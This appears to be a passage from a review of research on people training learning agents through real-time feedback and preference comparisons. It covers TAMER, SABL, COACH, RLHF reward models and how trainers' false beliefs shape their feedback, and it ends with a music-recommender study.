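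Trainers' balance of reward and punishment also varied with the discount factor, although nobody had told them about it. At $\gamma = 0$, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. This trainer seems to have revised their mental model of the robot after seeing how it reacted. The group figures can't establish that the other trainers did the same, because a robot that wanders about gives its trainer more to punish.

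A short-sighted agent learns a route without learning where the route is meant to lead, a weakness its trainer can easily miss. Knox and Stone demonstrated this with a version of the task in which reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start without ending the session. In this version, far-sighted robots could learn as well as short-sighted ones. The researchers then blocked the best path just before the goal and tested the robots that had been trained successfully. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 9 of 19 robots found another way round, but none did at $\gamma = 0.7$ or $\gamma = 0$.

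This case is like that of the moved rug. The trainers had instructions to teach the robot to find water, and anyone who has watched it walk straight there several times could reasonably think that it is looking for water. Knox and Stone tested only the robots, but the blocked path would also be a good test of whether trainers can predict a robot's behavior, because someone who assumes that the robot shares their goal would wrongly predict what the short-sighted version does.

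### Showing trainers the agent's uncertainty or its score

In the standard version of TAMER, trainers see only the agent's moves. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, added displays of the agent's progress. They hoped the displays would help trainers understand how their feedback affected the agent's learning, and predicted that trainers would train for longer, give more feedback and end up with better agents. The agent played Tetris, in which a player stacks falling pieces and clears lines by filling them. TAMER used 46 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, to choose where each piece should land.

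Seventy people signed up online, but the researchers excluded 19 who had never started training or had trained several agents by using the wrong ID. Of the remaining 51, a control group of 16 used the standard interface. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the other 19 saw a similar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement. All 51 could train as often as they liked for seven days.

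The uncertainty bar measured something narrower than its name suggests. For each new state, the software found the three most similar states in which the trainer had already given feedback, and combined their distances $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from the new one:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the bar stands at 3.2. Once the trainer presses a key, the current state counts as having received feedback, so the distances become 0, 2 and 4 and the bar drops to 1.2. It drops by the same amount whether the trainer rewards or punishes the agent, and whether or not that feedback is right. The bar therefore shows where the agent lacks feedback, not where it is likely to play badly.

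| | Control | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Time spent training, against control | – | 2.2 times more (p < 0.02) | 1.3 times more (p = 0.05) |
| Key presses, against control | – | 1.7 times more (p = 0.03) | 3.9 times more (p < 0.02) |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 (p = 0.27) | 645.1 (p = 0.24) |

Both displays drew more feedback from trainers, but their effect on the agents' play is much less certain. Li and colleagues conclude that the performance display led to better agents and the uncertainty display to worse ones, which they liken to the management saying "you get what you measure". However, neither difference in final score is statistically significant. The tests were also one-tailed (for a difference in one direction only), and the more usual two-tailed tests would give p-values about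 twice as large. The researchers note that the three groups stayed in the same order throughout training, but this adds little because the scores at every stage come from the same 51 trainers.

The researchers also asked why more feedback might do harm. After the first few hundred moves, trainers with the uncertainty display gave feedback on a wider range of boards than the others, including many with a hump in the middle. The researchers suspected that these trainers sometimes pressed a key just to lower the bar. To test this, they added random feedback to the control group's records, on moves that had received none. When they added it to 25% of these moves, the simulated agents' average uncertainty and final scores came close to those of the real uncertainty group. So distraction could explain the lower scores, if the display did lower them.

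Nobody measured whether the trainers understood the agent. Thirty-eight people completed a questionnaire on how they felt about the agent and the training, and on how empathetic and competitive they were. None of its questions tested whether they could predict where the agent would place a piece or explain what the bars meant.

The amount of feedback shows that trainers were willing to keep going, but it can't replace those questions. The sharp rise in the uncertainty group's feedback suggests that many had noticed that key presses lowered the bar, which is functional knowledge of the display. Someone who also understood how the software calculated the bar would have known that a careless press lowered it as much as a careful one, and so would have had less reason to try to lower it. Trainers may even have given the extra feedback because they mistook a low bar for a sign that the agent had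 learned the right move. Asking them what pressing the wrong key would do to the bar and to the agent's next move would have shown whether they misunderstood it.

### What a trainer's silence means

In this version of TAMER, learning stops when the trainer presses no key and resumes at the next key press. But people may mean something by not responding. A dog trainer who gives treats for correct behaviour, for example, expects the dog to learn from a missing treat. Loftin, Peng and colleagues explain in *Learning Something from Nothing* that recording silence as a reward of zero doesn't capture this. A zero could mean that the agent avoided a −1 and should keep doing what it did, or that it missed a +1 and should try something else.

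Their solution is to work out what silence means for each trainer. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning, or SABL, which Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe in full, treats feedback as evidence about which action the trainer considers correct. The model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an action they consider correct with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability $\mu^-$. The chance of silence is then:

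$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^+ + \varepsilon\,\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\,\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^-$$

In the researchers' experiments, a virtual dog had to run towards whichever of four sides a rat was coming from. Before any feedback, each side has a 25% chance of being correct. A trainer might never misjudge an action, but stay silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the dog runs left and this trainer says nothing, the weight on "left" becomes 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the weight on each of the other three sides becomes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Dividing by the total of 0.7 gives "left" a probability of 3.6%, so the dog will try another side next time.

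If the trainer misjudges one action in twenty, silence is only about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, and the probability of "left" is still 5.1%. If the trainer instead speaks up mainly about mistakes, the same silence raises the probability of "left" from 25% to 75%. If the trainer is silent equally often after right and wrong actions, silence carries no information.

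SABL relies on assumptions about the trainer's habits that are set in advance. In simulations where these assumptions were the reverse of the trainer's actual habits, it usually failed to learn the task at all. An extended version, I-SABL, infers the habits during training. Once explicit rewards and punishments have made the correct action clear in some situations, I-SABL can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and wrong actions there, and use the result to interpret silence elsewhere.

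Trainers differ in how they give feedback. In two studies with volunteers, some of whom came from dog-training groups, trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. In another 93, they usually responded to both correct and wrong actions. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards alone, which suggests that they applied their ideas about dogs to the program. Paid participants recruited online mostly responded to both kinds of action, and whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

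I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. This is good evidence that the silence contained information, but not that trainers knew how the agent would use it. A trainer who withholds a reward as a mild punishment is wrong about how Li and colleagues' TAMER agent works but right about I-SABL. I-SABL thus makes the trainer's mental model sounder by changing the agent, without teaching the trainer anything.

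Loftin and colleagues also tried a display that showed two small groups of trainers what percentage of the dog's policy was currently correct. These groups' habits of reward and punishment did not differ significantly from those of other trainers. Afterwards, the researchers asked people to describe their own training strategy, but not how the dog learned.

### Judging an action against what the agent usually does

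TAMER and SABL both assume that an action deserves the same response however well the agent is doing overall. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, rating every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). For the first two rounds, the dog followed a bad route through the green squares, an acceptable detour or the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

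Everyone's dog took the same first step in that third round, but people rated it differently. Those whose dog had been bad gave the step an average of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among those whose dog had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the best route. So trainers judge an agent against its past behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such judgements with the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the agent would do on average under its current policy $\pi$:

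$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

If the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10, then taking the detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always takes the bad route, −4 for one that always takes the best route, and 0 for one that already takes the detour. The experiment only partly fits this, because people punished the dog that kept taking the detour at least as much as the one that switched to it from the best route. They may have expected the dog to improve with training and punished it when it didn't.

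COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, builds the idea into a learning rule. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$, and after each piece of feedback $f$ the algorithm updates them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and its gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\pi$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the action's probability keeps actions from gaining extra weight just because the agent takes them often. In a common kind of policy that gives each action a preference score, one unit of praise raises the chosen action's score by $\alpha(1-\pi)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the increase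 is 0.05 for an action the agent takes half the time and 0.01 for one it takes nine times in ten.

Praise can weaken a behaviour in TAMER, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a small wheeled robot. They taught a version of TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove off. The earlier burst of rewards had led the model to predict a large total for staying, so a single reward fell short and lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. This would baffle a trainer who believes that praise always strengthens a behaviour. That belief is correct for COACH, which learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers,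 so the demonstration is little evidence of how other users would fare.

If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, COACH is guaranteed to settle on a policy that small changes can't improve. To give such feedback, the trainer would have to know the agent's policy exactly, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that people can only estimate it by watching. The guarantee therefore depends on the trainer having an accurate mental model of the agent. The dog experiment shows that people can keep track of one short route after seeing it twice, but it doesn't show whether they could predict the dog's behaviour from another square. The researchers leave open how people picture an agent's policy and how much that picture differs from the real one.

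Later work on COACH concentrated on the algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to agents that learn from raw pixels in *Minecraft*. Others had extended TAMER to raw pixels a year earlier, using deep neural networks. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reported that COACH can perform poorly under three plausible kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. It proposed a variant of COACH and proved that the variant converges under all three.

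### Real-time feedback in 2025 and 2026

The idea that human feedback is not an ordinary reward has since become standard. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the central theoretical contribution of this line of research. The paper classes TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback, and COACH as one that guides the policy directly.

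Current systems still have to cope with trainers whose standards change. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses recordings of 50 people rating agents in three visual games, for five or ten minutes per game, on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The recordings come from GUIDE, a 2024 system that trains agents on such ratings and also fits a reward model to them, so the agent can keep learning after the person leaves. Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. They think trainers reward exploration early on and later expect results, much as the trainers in the dog experiment judged the same step by what had come before. Their evidence is a set of plots that place similar behaviours close together and colour them by rating. The plots show that the ratings are inconsistent but don't establish the cause, since inattention or late responses could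 produce the same mixture of colours.

*Pref-GUIDE* avoids the problem by comparing ratings only with others from the same five seconds, when the trainer's standard has had little time to change. Each window holds ten ratings, which makes 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the algorithm treats them as equal. Otherwise it treats the behaviour with the higher rating as the one the person preferred. It then fits a reward model to these comparisons. A further version combines many trainers' reward models by voting, and Ji and Chen report that its agents outperformed even those trained on rewards designed by experts.

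These improvements could make the agent harder for its trainer to understand. If the agent keeps learning after the trainer leaves, a mental model that was accurate at the end of the session can quickly go out of date. With voting, the agent also learns from strangers' judgements, which the trainer never saw.

An agent's appearance may affect the feedback people give it, though it does not show them what the agent has learned. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) explores how a robot's looks relate to people's tendency to give too much positive feedback. Loftin and colleagues had earlier found no clear effect of appearance with their dogs and robots.

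*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to the displays that Li and colleagues tried, because it gives users a broader view of what an agent can do. Its interface lets them compare groups of behaviours rather than the usual two at a time. Ten experts used both interfaces and gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the new one, which also produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. The researchers do not claim statistical significance because the sample was so small. Seeing many behaviours side by side might well help people predict what the agent will do, but the study set out to measure efficiency, usefulness and ease of use instead.

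## Preference learning and the beliefs behind users' choices

Interfaces that ask trainers to compare behaviours rather than score them belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known as a way of training chat assistants to do what people want. Usually, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to score well on a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Trainers can make these choices without split-second timing or any knowledge of the algorithm. But their choices depend partly on what they believe about the world and the agent, and the standard algorithms treat the choices as if they depended only on what the trainers want.

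### From comparisons to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks, which learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. The software showed a person pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picked one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. The software also refitted the reward model to all the answers so far.

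The reward model gives every moment in a clip a predicted reward, and these add up to a total $\hat{R}$ for the clip. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma_1$ to clip $\sigma_2$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma_2)}}$$

Suppose the household robot's reward model gives the route over the rug a total of 2 and the detour a total of 1. The formula then predicts a 27% chance, $e^1/(e^1+e^2)$, that the owner will pick the detour. The model's error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, so it is 1.31 if the owner picks the detour and 0.31 if the owner picks the rug route. When the owner picks the detour, fitting the model reduces the error by raising the detour's total and lowering the rug route's. If the two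 totals swap, the model gives the detour a 73% chance.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. The size of that difference depends on how consistently the person chooses. An owner who picked the detour every time would push the totals further and further apart, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction below 95%.

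With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Contractors made most of the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers themselves taught one robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They reported that the method worked even when the raters did not understand the algorithm.

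Raters could still learn something about the agent, since the clips showed its latest behaviour. But the software fitted three reward models on different samples of the answers and chose the pairs of clips on which these models disagreed most, so raters mostly saw behaviour that was hard to score, which may not have been typical. They also couldn't connect an answer with its effect, because each answer changed a reward model they couldn't see, and the policy changed later.

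When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at *Pong* but not to score any, and kept up endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent had moved on to behaviour nobody had compared. A trainer who left after making those comparisons would have had no reason to expect this.

Developers still use this two-step procedure, but they can also use direct methods, which skip the reinforcement-learning step and adjust the policy straight from the comparisons (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*). These methods make the same assumptions about how people choose, so they have the same problem if those assumptions are wrong.

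### Why compare rather than rate

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, found one reason scores vary. They ran six randomised trials with 900 online workers in all. Each worker watched two videos of agents playing an Atari game and rated each agent from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second video always showed a middling player, and the first showed a beginner, an expert or another middling player.

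In all three games tested, workers rated the middling player higher if they had just watched a beginner and lower if they had just watched an expert. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*. Showing the game score did not remove it. In *Pong*, with the score shown, workers still rated the player higher after watching a beginner, but the drop after watching an expert fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). The effect was also not significant when the second video came from late in training, perhaps because that player was hard to tell from the expert.

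The dog trainers studied by MacGlashan and colleagues also rated the same step differently depending on what came before. The COACH algorithm uses such ratings as information about whether the agent is improving, while Ramesh and colleagues treat the difference as a bias. Either way, a low rating after an excellent run is poor evidence that the trainer thinks the agent has got worse.

Ramesh and colleagues also report that contrast effects can reduce an agent's performance by up to 98%, but this figure comes from simulated trainers that shrank their rewards as the agent's best score rose. In *Breakout*, the agent's average score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when the rewards shrank steeply with every new record. When the simulated trainer adjusted its standard only once, halfway through, and by a gentler rule, the average rose to 40.9. The trials with people measured one rating after one video, so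 they can't show which simulated trainer is more realistic.

Comparisons should reduce this problem because a trainer who has become stricter is stricter about both clips. Comparisons don't help, though, if the trainer is wrong about what the clips show.

### How a false belief becomes a preference

A hypothetical agent has two routes to its goal. The short one crosses a tile at the edge of a cliff, and the other takes four extra steps inland. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. It never actually falls from the edge tile, but a user who believes it has a one-in-three chance of falling there expects it to lose about 33 points, so they prefer the detour, where the extra steps lose it only 4.

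A learner that assumes the user knows this will misread the choice. It scores the short route 4 points higher, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a person with these priorities a 98% chance of choosing it. When the user repeatedly picks the detour, the learner can't attribute this to a fear of falling, because it has no way to represent a belief that differs from the facts, so it can only change the reward. Neither route includes a fall, so if the reward model scores only steps and falls, the learner will infer that the user likes the extra steps. The agent may then take the long way everywhere, even where there is no cliff.

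A reward model that also scored edge tiles could learn that the user dislikes edges. This would do less damage, but the agent would keep avoiding the edge after the user found out it was safe, because the model had recorded the user's mistaken belief as a preference.

This can happen with real users only if their beliefs about the ground affect their feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, using a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University. The participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who wants a cookie at the far side of a grid full of holes. Steps and falls carried the same penalties as in the example above, and on slippery ground Elfie had a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole from any tile next to it. The 20 maps were built so that the best route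 for firm ground differed clearly from the best route for slippery ground.

In the first stage, all participants saw pictures of a grassy landscape and an icy one, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on each of two plans, one along the edge and one away from it. They also drew their own route, which gave the researchers a baseline for behaviour as well as belief.

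In the second stage, participants read one of two short texts, again chosen at random. One said that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, and the other that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both described the ground without recommending a route. Participants rated the risk again and then gave feedback in three games, in random order:

- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
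- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the "off" game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped the plan at that point and made Elfie plan again from there.

The researchers scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes came to the best ones for slippery ground rather than firm ground. To estimate how much of the text's effect on feedback came from changing people's beliefs, they multiplied the text's effect on the risk rating by the rating's effect on feedback. In the table below, the second row relates belief to feedback, and the other rows compare people who read the reassuring text with people who read the warning. Risk ratings and feedback are in standard deviations, and a negative effect on feedback means a shift towards routes suited to firm ground.

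| | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the text on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of perceived risk on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect of the text, through perceived risk | −0.593 (95% interval −0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Remaining direct effect of the text | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Both intervals exclude zero, so the trial supports the claim that beliefs about the ground change feedback even when the goal stays the same. Changes in belief account for a little over half of the text's total effect on grass and about a third on ice. The rest could be because a single 1-to-5 rating measures belief only roughly, or because some people planned the kind of route they thought the text called for.

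The second row is also weaker evidence than the first. The researchers randomised the texts but couldn't randomise the beliefs, and a cautious person might both rate the edge as risky and plan wide routes for other reasons. The baseline measures correct for some of this. The trial also didn't fit a reward model to the feedback, so it doesn't show how far wrong the learned reward would have been. Shaheen and colleagues cite Gong and Zhang, who found that an algorithm that ignores a person's false beliefs can infer the opposite of what that person wants.

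The effect did not differ significantly between the three games, so a developer who switched from comparisons to corrections would probably still collect feedback shaped by the same mistakes.

### Would training correct the belief?

The trial leaves this open, because Elfie never walked any of the routes. Shaheen and colleagues deliberately left out the walking, since participants who saw Elfie slip or stay upright would have changed their minds during the experiment. In ordinary interactive training, people see the results, and a user who watched an agent cross the edge safely twenty times might well stop worrying about it.

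Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the agent is always enough to correct a user's false belief. A user who is afraid of the edge will stop the agent before it gets there, or choose the other route every time, and so will never see the crossing that would prove them wrong. Cross-training, in which a person and a robot swap roles, may bring their mental models closer together, but the researchers argue that a firmly held false belief could persist even then.

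This is a problem for the idea that people understand an agent better by training it. Controlling the agent is supposed to help trainers because they can try things out, but here it lets them avoid testing whether the ground is firm. A yoked observer of the same session would learn no more, since they would see the same detours. Someone who had read that the ground was firm would know more about it than either. In the trial, a few lines of text moved the average risk rating by 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations. But people believed the text without seeing any evidence for it, so a wrong explanation would presumably have changed the ratings just as much.

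### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a quick road along a cliff or by a slower one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so the right choice depends on how well the car will drive after training, which a user may misjudge even if they understand the danger of the cliff.

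The formula used by Christiano and colleagues has no place for this, because it counts only the reward within the clip. A later version replaces reward with advantage, which COACH also uses, and so takes account of what happens after the clip ends. That version assumes that the agent will behave perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent with the one the person imagines, whose policy is $\pi_b$. Leaving out discounting and a scaling factor, the formula becomes:

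$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\sum_{\sigma_1} A^{\pi_b}(s,a)}}{e^{\sum_{\sigma_1} A^{\pi_b}(s,a)} + e^{\sum_{\sigma_2} A^{\pi_b}(s,a)}}$$

An agent can choose a safe move worth 0 points or a risky move that leads to a fork, where the correct turn wins 1 point and the wrong turn loses 1. A trainer who expects the agent to turn correctly 80% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and prefers it. If the trained agent turns correctly only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the trainer's advice makes the agent worse even though the trainer understood the goal perfectly.

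Trainers would therefore need to know how good the agent will be once it has learned from them to give ideal feedback. COACH is less strict, requiring them to know only the current policy. Dandekar and colleagues show that under idealised conditions, with noise-free choices and no generalisation between situations, misjudging an action's value by $\delta$ lowers the agent's return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 point can lower the return by up to 10 points.

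They also simulated the problem on a grid with a goal and two cliff tiles. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, however well it was trained, and a simulated rater chose between routes on the basis of a possibly mistaken idea of that share. The cells show the agent's average return after training:

| Random moves the rater assumes | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
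|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate rater got the best result from three of the four agents. A rater who expected perfection taught the clumsiest agents to walk close to the cliffs, and they often fell off. But the agent that made 10% of its moves at random did twice as well with a rater who thought it made no random moves as with one who knew the true rate. The results also didn't get steadily worse as the rater's error grew. So more accurate beliefs about the agent generally help, but they don't guarantee better teaching.

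Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated self-driving car to test whether real people's choices depend on what they think an agent can do. One group first watched video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle instead of waiting behind it.

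People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015), though the researchers call the effect small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it isn't clear whether the crash lowered people's confidence, the good driving raised it, or both.

The researchers also filtered the data heavily. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers analysed 138 of these, using only the answers that participants said they were extremely confident about. They argue that unsure answers on such platforms often come from people who aren't paying attention. That may be true, but the beliefs of people who are unsure whether the car can overtake are just the sort that should matter.

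The researchers used participants' written answers about which skills the car should learn as evidence that the videos had changed beliefs about it. GPT-4, a language model, rated how safe each answer made the car sound, and gave lower ratings to answers from the group that had seen the crash. Those participants may simply have been describing the crash. A prediction test, such as asking how often in ten attempts the car would overtake safely, would have measured the belief more directly. It would also have shown whether the belief was accurate, which this study could not, because the videos portrayed the same car to the two groups in opposite ways.

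Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current agent behaves at intervals during training, so that their expectations stay up to date. They add that the examples must be representative, because a developer could otherwise steer people's choices by hiding the agent's failures. By that standard, the pairs that Christiano and colleagues picked for disagreement are a poor basis for judging what an agent can do. Such demonstrations still need to be tested with people in a full training loop to see whether they would lead to better agents.

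### When the agent is a chat assistant

People who use a chat assistant can shape it in several ways, which differ in what they change and how soon. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is evaluative feedback. The developer may combine it with other people's ratings to train a later model, but pressing the button does not retrain the model that wrote the answer. A correction typed into the conversation affects the next answer, because the model takes the whole conversation into account. Its influence usually ends with that conversation unless the software saves it.

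Saved memories and standing instructions are text that the software adds to the model's input in later conversations. They are the closest a user can come to editing an assistant directly. The user can usually read and delete them, so they are far easier to inspect than a reward model. But as with the changed arrow in the robot's grid, the user still has to foresee how the edit will work with everything else. An instruction to keep answers short, written with emails in mind, may also remove a needed warning from an answer about medicines.

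Users could easily form false beliefs about how their input affects the assistant. Answers vary by chance, so a user who presses thumbs-down, asks again and gets a better answer may well believe that the thumbs-down caused the improvement. A user who corrects the assistant may expect it to remember the correction the next day, but whether it does can depend on a setting they have never looked at. A user with a sound mental model would know which of their inputs had changed the assistant they were talking to, and for how long.

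Like paid raters, the people who planned Elfie's routes or compared clips of the car never used the agent themselves. To measure what users learn by shaping their own assistant, a researcher could ask them to predict how it will answer new requests, including some where their saved instructions conflict with common sense. Running each request several times would help, because one surprising answer may be a fluke. The matching observer would read the same conversations and saved instructions without having written any of them. Asking users separately what a thumbs-down will change by tomorrow would test whether they know how the system learns.

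Some related evidence concerns what people do when they know that their choices will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the standard game, a rejection leaves both with nothing. The participants responded to offers, and some of them learned beforehand that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the research, reports roughly 200 to 300 participants per experiment and payouts of $1 to $6.

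People who thought they were training the AI held out for fairer offers, even when this cost them money and they would not benefit from the training. They used their decisions partly as lessons, much as Sophie's trainers used rewards as hints. An algorithm that treated these decisions as plain reports of what people want would overestimate how much they care about fairness when they aren't training an AI. The same kind of error could occur with an assistant if users give the ratings they think will teach it well rather than ratings that match their reactions.

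The experiments don't show whether participants understood how the AI would learn from a rejection. The researchers did not ask about motives either, and Kool told the university that the setting may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same team tried to separate an intuitive response to social norms from a deliberate attempt to gain more. Whatever the reason, participants who had trained the AI still held out for fairer offers when they came back for another round and were told that their decisions would no longer train anything.

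## Personalising the AuPair music recommender for five days

Participants in *Tell me more?* used the agent they trained, unlike the people who compared clips of a car. They listened to AuPair, an internet radio service, in their own time over five days. Half of them also had a short lesson in how it chose songs, so the study covers both practice and explanation.

### How AuPair chose songs and how listeners changed its choices

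A listener started a station by naming one artist. AuPair then built a playlist by moving through a network of similar artists, using a library of more than 36,000 songs by about 5,300 artists. It treated two artists as similar if people described their music in similar terms, which it took from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages. To decide how much each term mattered, it used tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). One common version is:

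$$\text{weight} = \text{tf} \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

Here, tf is how often the term appears in descriptions of the artist, $N$ is the number of artists, and $n$ is the number whose descriptions include the term. Suppose "oldies" applies to 1,060 of the 5,300 artists and "Merseybeat" to only 53. If both terms appear equally often in descriptions of the Beatles, "Merseybeat" gets nearly three times the weight, because ln 100 is 4.6 and ln 5 is 1.6. A listener who wants more music like the Beatles should therefore ask for "Merseybeat", but the interface did not explain this.

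Listeners could change a station in four ways:

- They could rate a song on a five-point scale.
- They could comment on its attributes, for example that it was too mellow and the next one should be more energetic.
- They could tell the station to prefer or avoid a term such as "garage rock", which changed that term's weight in the comparison of artists.
- They could set limits, such as no songs from the 1980s, which removed part of the library from the search.

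A rating is evaluative feedback, while terms and limits are close to direct edits. Listeners could hear the effect in the songs that followed, but it was hard to tell why a song was disappointing. The term might have been too broad, or the library might have lacked the right music, which some participants complained about.

### Fifteen extra minutes

The 62 participants were between 18 and 35, and only one had any background in computer science. Each received $40. The researchers randomly assigned 32 of them to a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, including tf-idf, where the terms came from, and how it extracted features such as tempo from audio files. Both groups had the same amount of hands-on practice. The researchers then asked everyone to use AuPair for at least two hours over the five days and to create at least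 three stations.

Participants took the same quiz after the tutorial and again on day 5, without learning which answers were right. Each of its six questions described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many of the options they could rule out, which the researchers turned into a confidence value from 1 to 4. A correct answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, so the comprehension score is:

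$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \text{correctness}_i \times \text{confidence}_i$$

The score runs from −24, for someone who is always wrong and always completely sure, to +24. Suppose a listener answers four questions correctly with confidence values of 4, 3, 2 and 2, and two wrongly with values of 1 and 4. The score is 11 − 5 = 6. If the listener gives the same answers on day 5 but is completely sure of all six, the score rises to 16 − 8 = 8, although they have learned nothing. Someone who guesses every answer will be wrong three times out of four on average, giving an average score of −3 at the lowest confidence and −12 at the highest, so a score of zero does not mean that a listener knows nothing.

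### What five days of use changed

The taught group scored higher on day 1 (p = 0.004) and on day 5 (p < 0.001). Confidence doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers found nearly the same result when they left it out of the score. However, they had based the lesson on how the recommender responded to each thing a listener could do in AuPair, and the quiz asked which of these things to do. The taught group might have had a smaller advantage on a test that matched the lesson less closely, such as predicting which artist AuPair would play next.

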